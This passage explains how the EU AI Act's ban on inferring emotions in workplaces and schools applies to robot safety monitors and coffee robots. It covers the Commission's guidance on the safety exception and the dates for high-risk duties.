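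Consent is also less meaningful at work, because the worker at the bench may feel that she cannot refuse her employer, whereas a student who dislikes the cameras can get coffee somewhere else. The worker may also worry that a record of her frowns will be used in her next performance review.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

European law limits how employers may use such a system, even if workers consent. *Article 5* (2024) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44* (2024), which explains the ban's purpose, refers to the risk of unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. A coffee robot that inferred its customers' emotions in an EU university hallway could also fall under the ban.

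The rule remains in force. A July 2026 amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that they concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate material made without consent.

The European Commission's official guidance, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), distinguishes observing an expression from inferring a feeling. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that concluding a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting their smile does not. Systems that detect physical states such as pain or fatigue are also outside the ban, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. So are systems that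 infer emotions from written text without biometric data.

The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that it does not cover monitoring of general wellbeing, so an employer may not use it to detect burnout or depression. Applied to the monitors described earlier, the guidance suggests roughly the following:

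| What the monitor does | Likely position in an EU workplace |
|---|---|
| Detects that a hand has jerked back | Outside the ban, because it infers no emotion |
| Detects pain when the arm presses on someone | Outside the ban, because pain is a physical state |
| Infers fear from a face and uses it only to slow the arm | Allowed if it qualifies for the safety exception |
| Infers stress from heart rate to improve wellbeing | Probably prohibited |

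It is harder to tell whether the ban covers a detector that goes straight from facial movements to "error" or "no error". Such a detector need not identify any emotion, but a designer might add confusion and frustration as an intermediate step, because people's reactions shift from one to the other as a fault recurs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. A safety monitor would also lose the safety exception if a manager started using its fear scores to decide who is suited to working with robots.

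The Act classes emotion recognition that remains legal as high-risk, so it will face further duties. According to Paul, Weiss, those duties apply from 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component of products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

A designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording movements instead of inferring feelings. To correct an unsafe path, an engineer needs to know, for example, that a worker pulled her hand back at 10:42 while the arm was 6 cm away and moving at 0.3 m/s. The log can leave out her name, images of her face and any guess at whether she was afraid.
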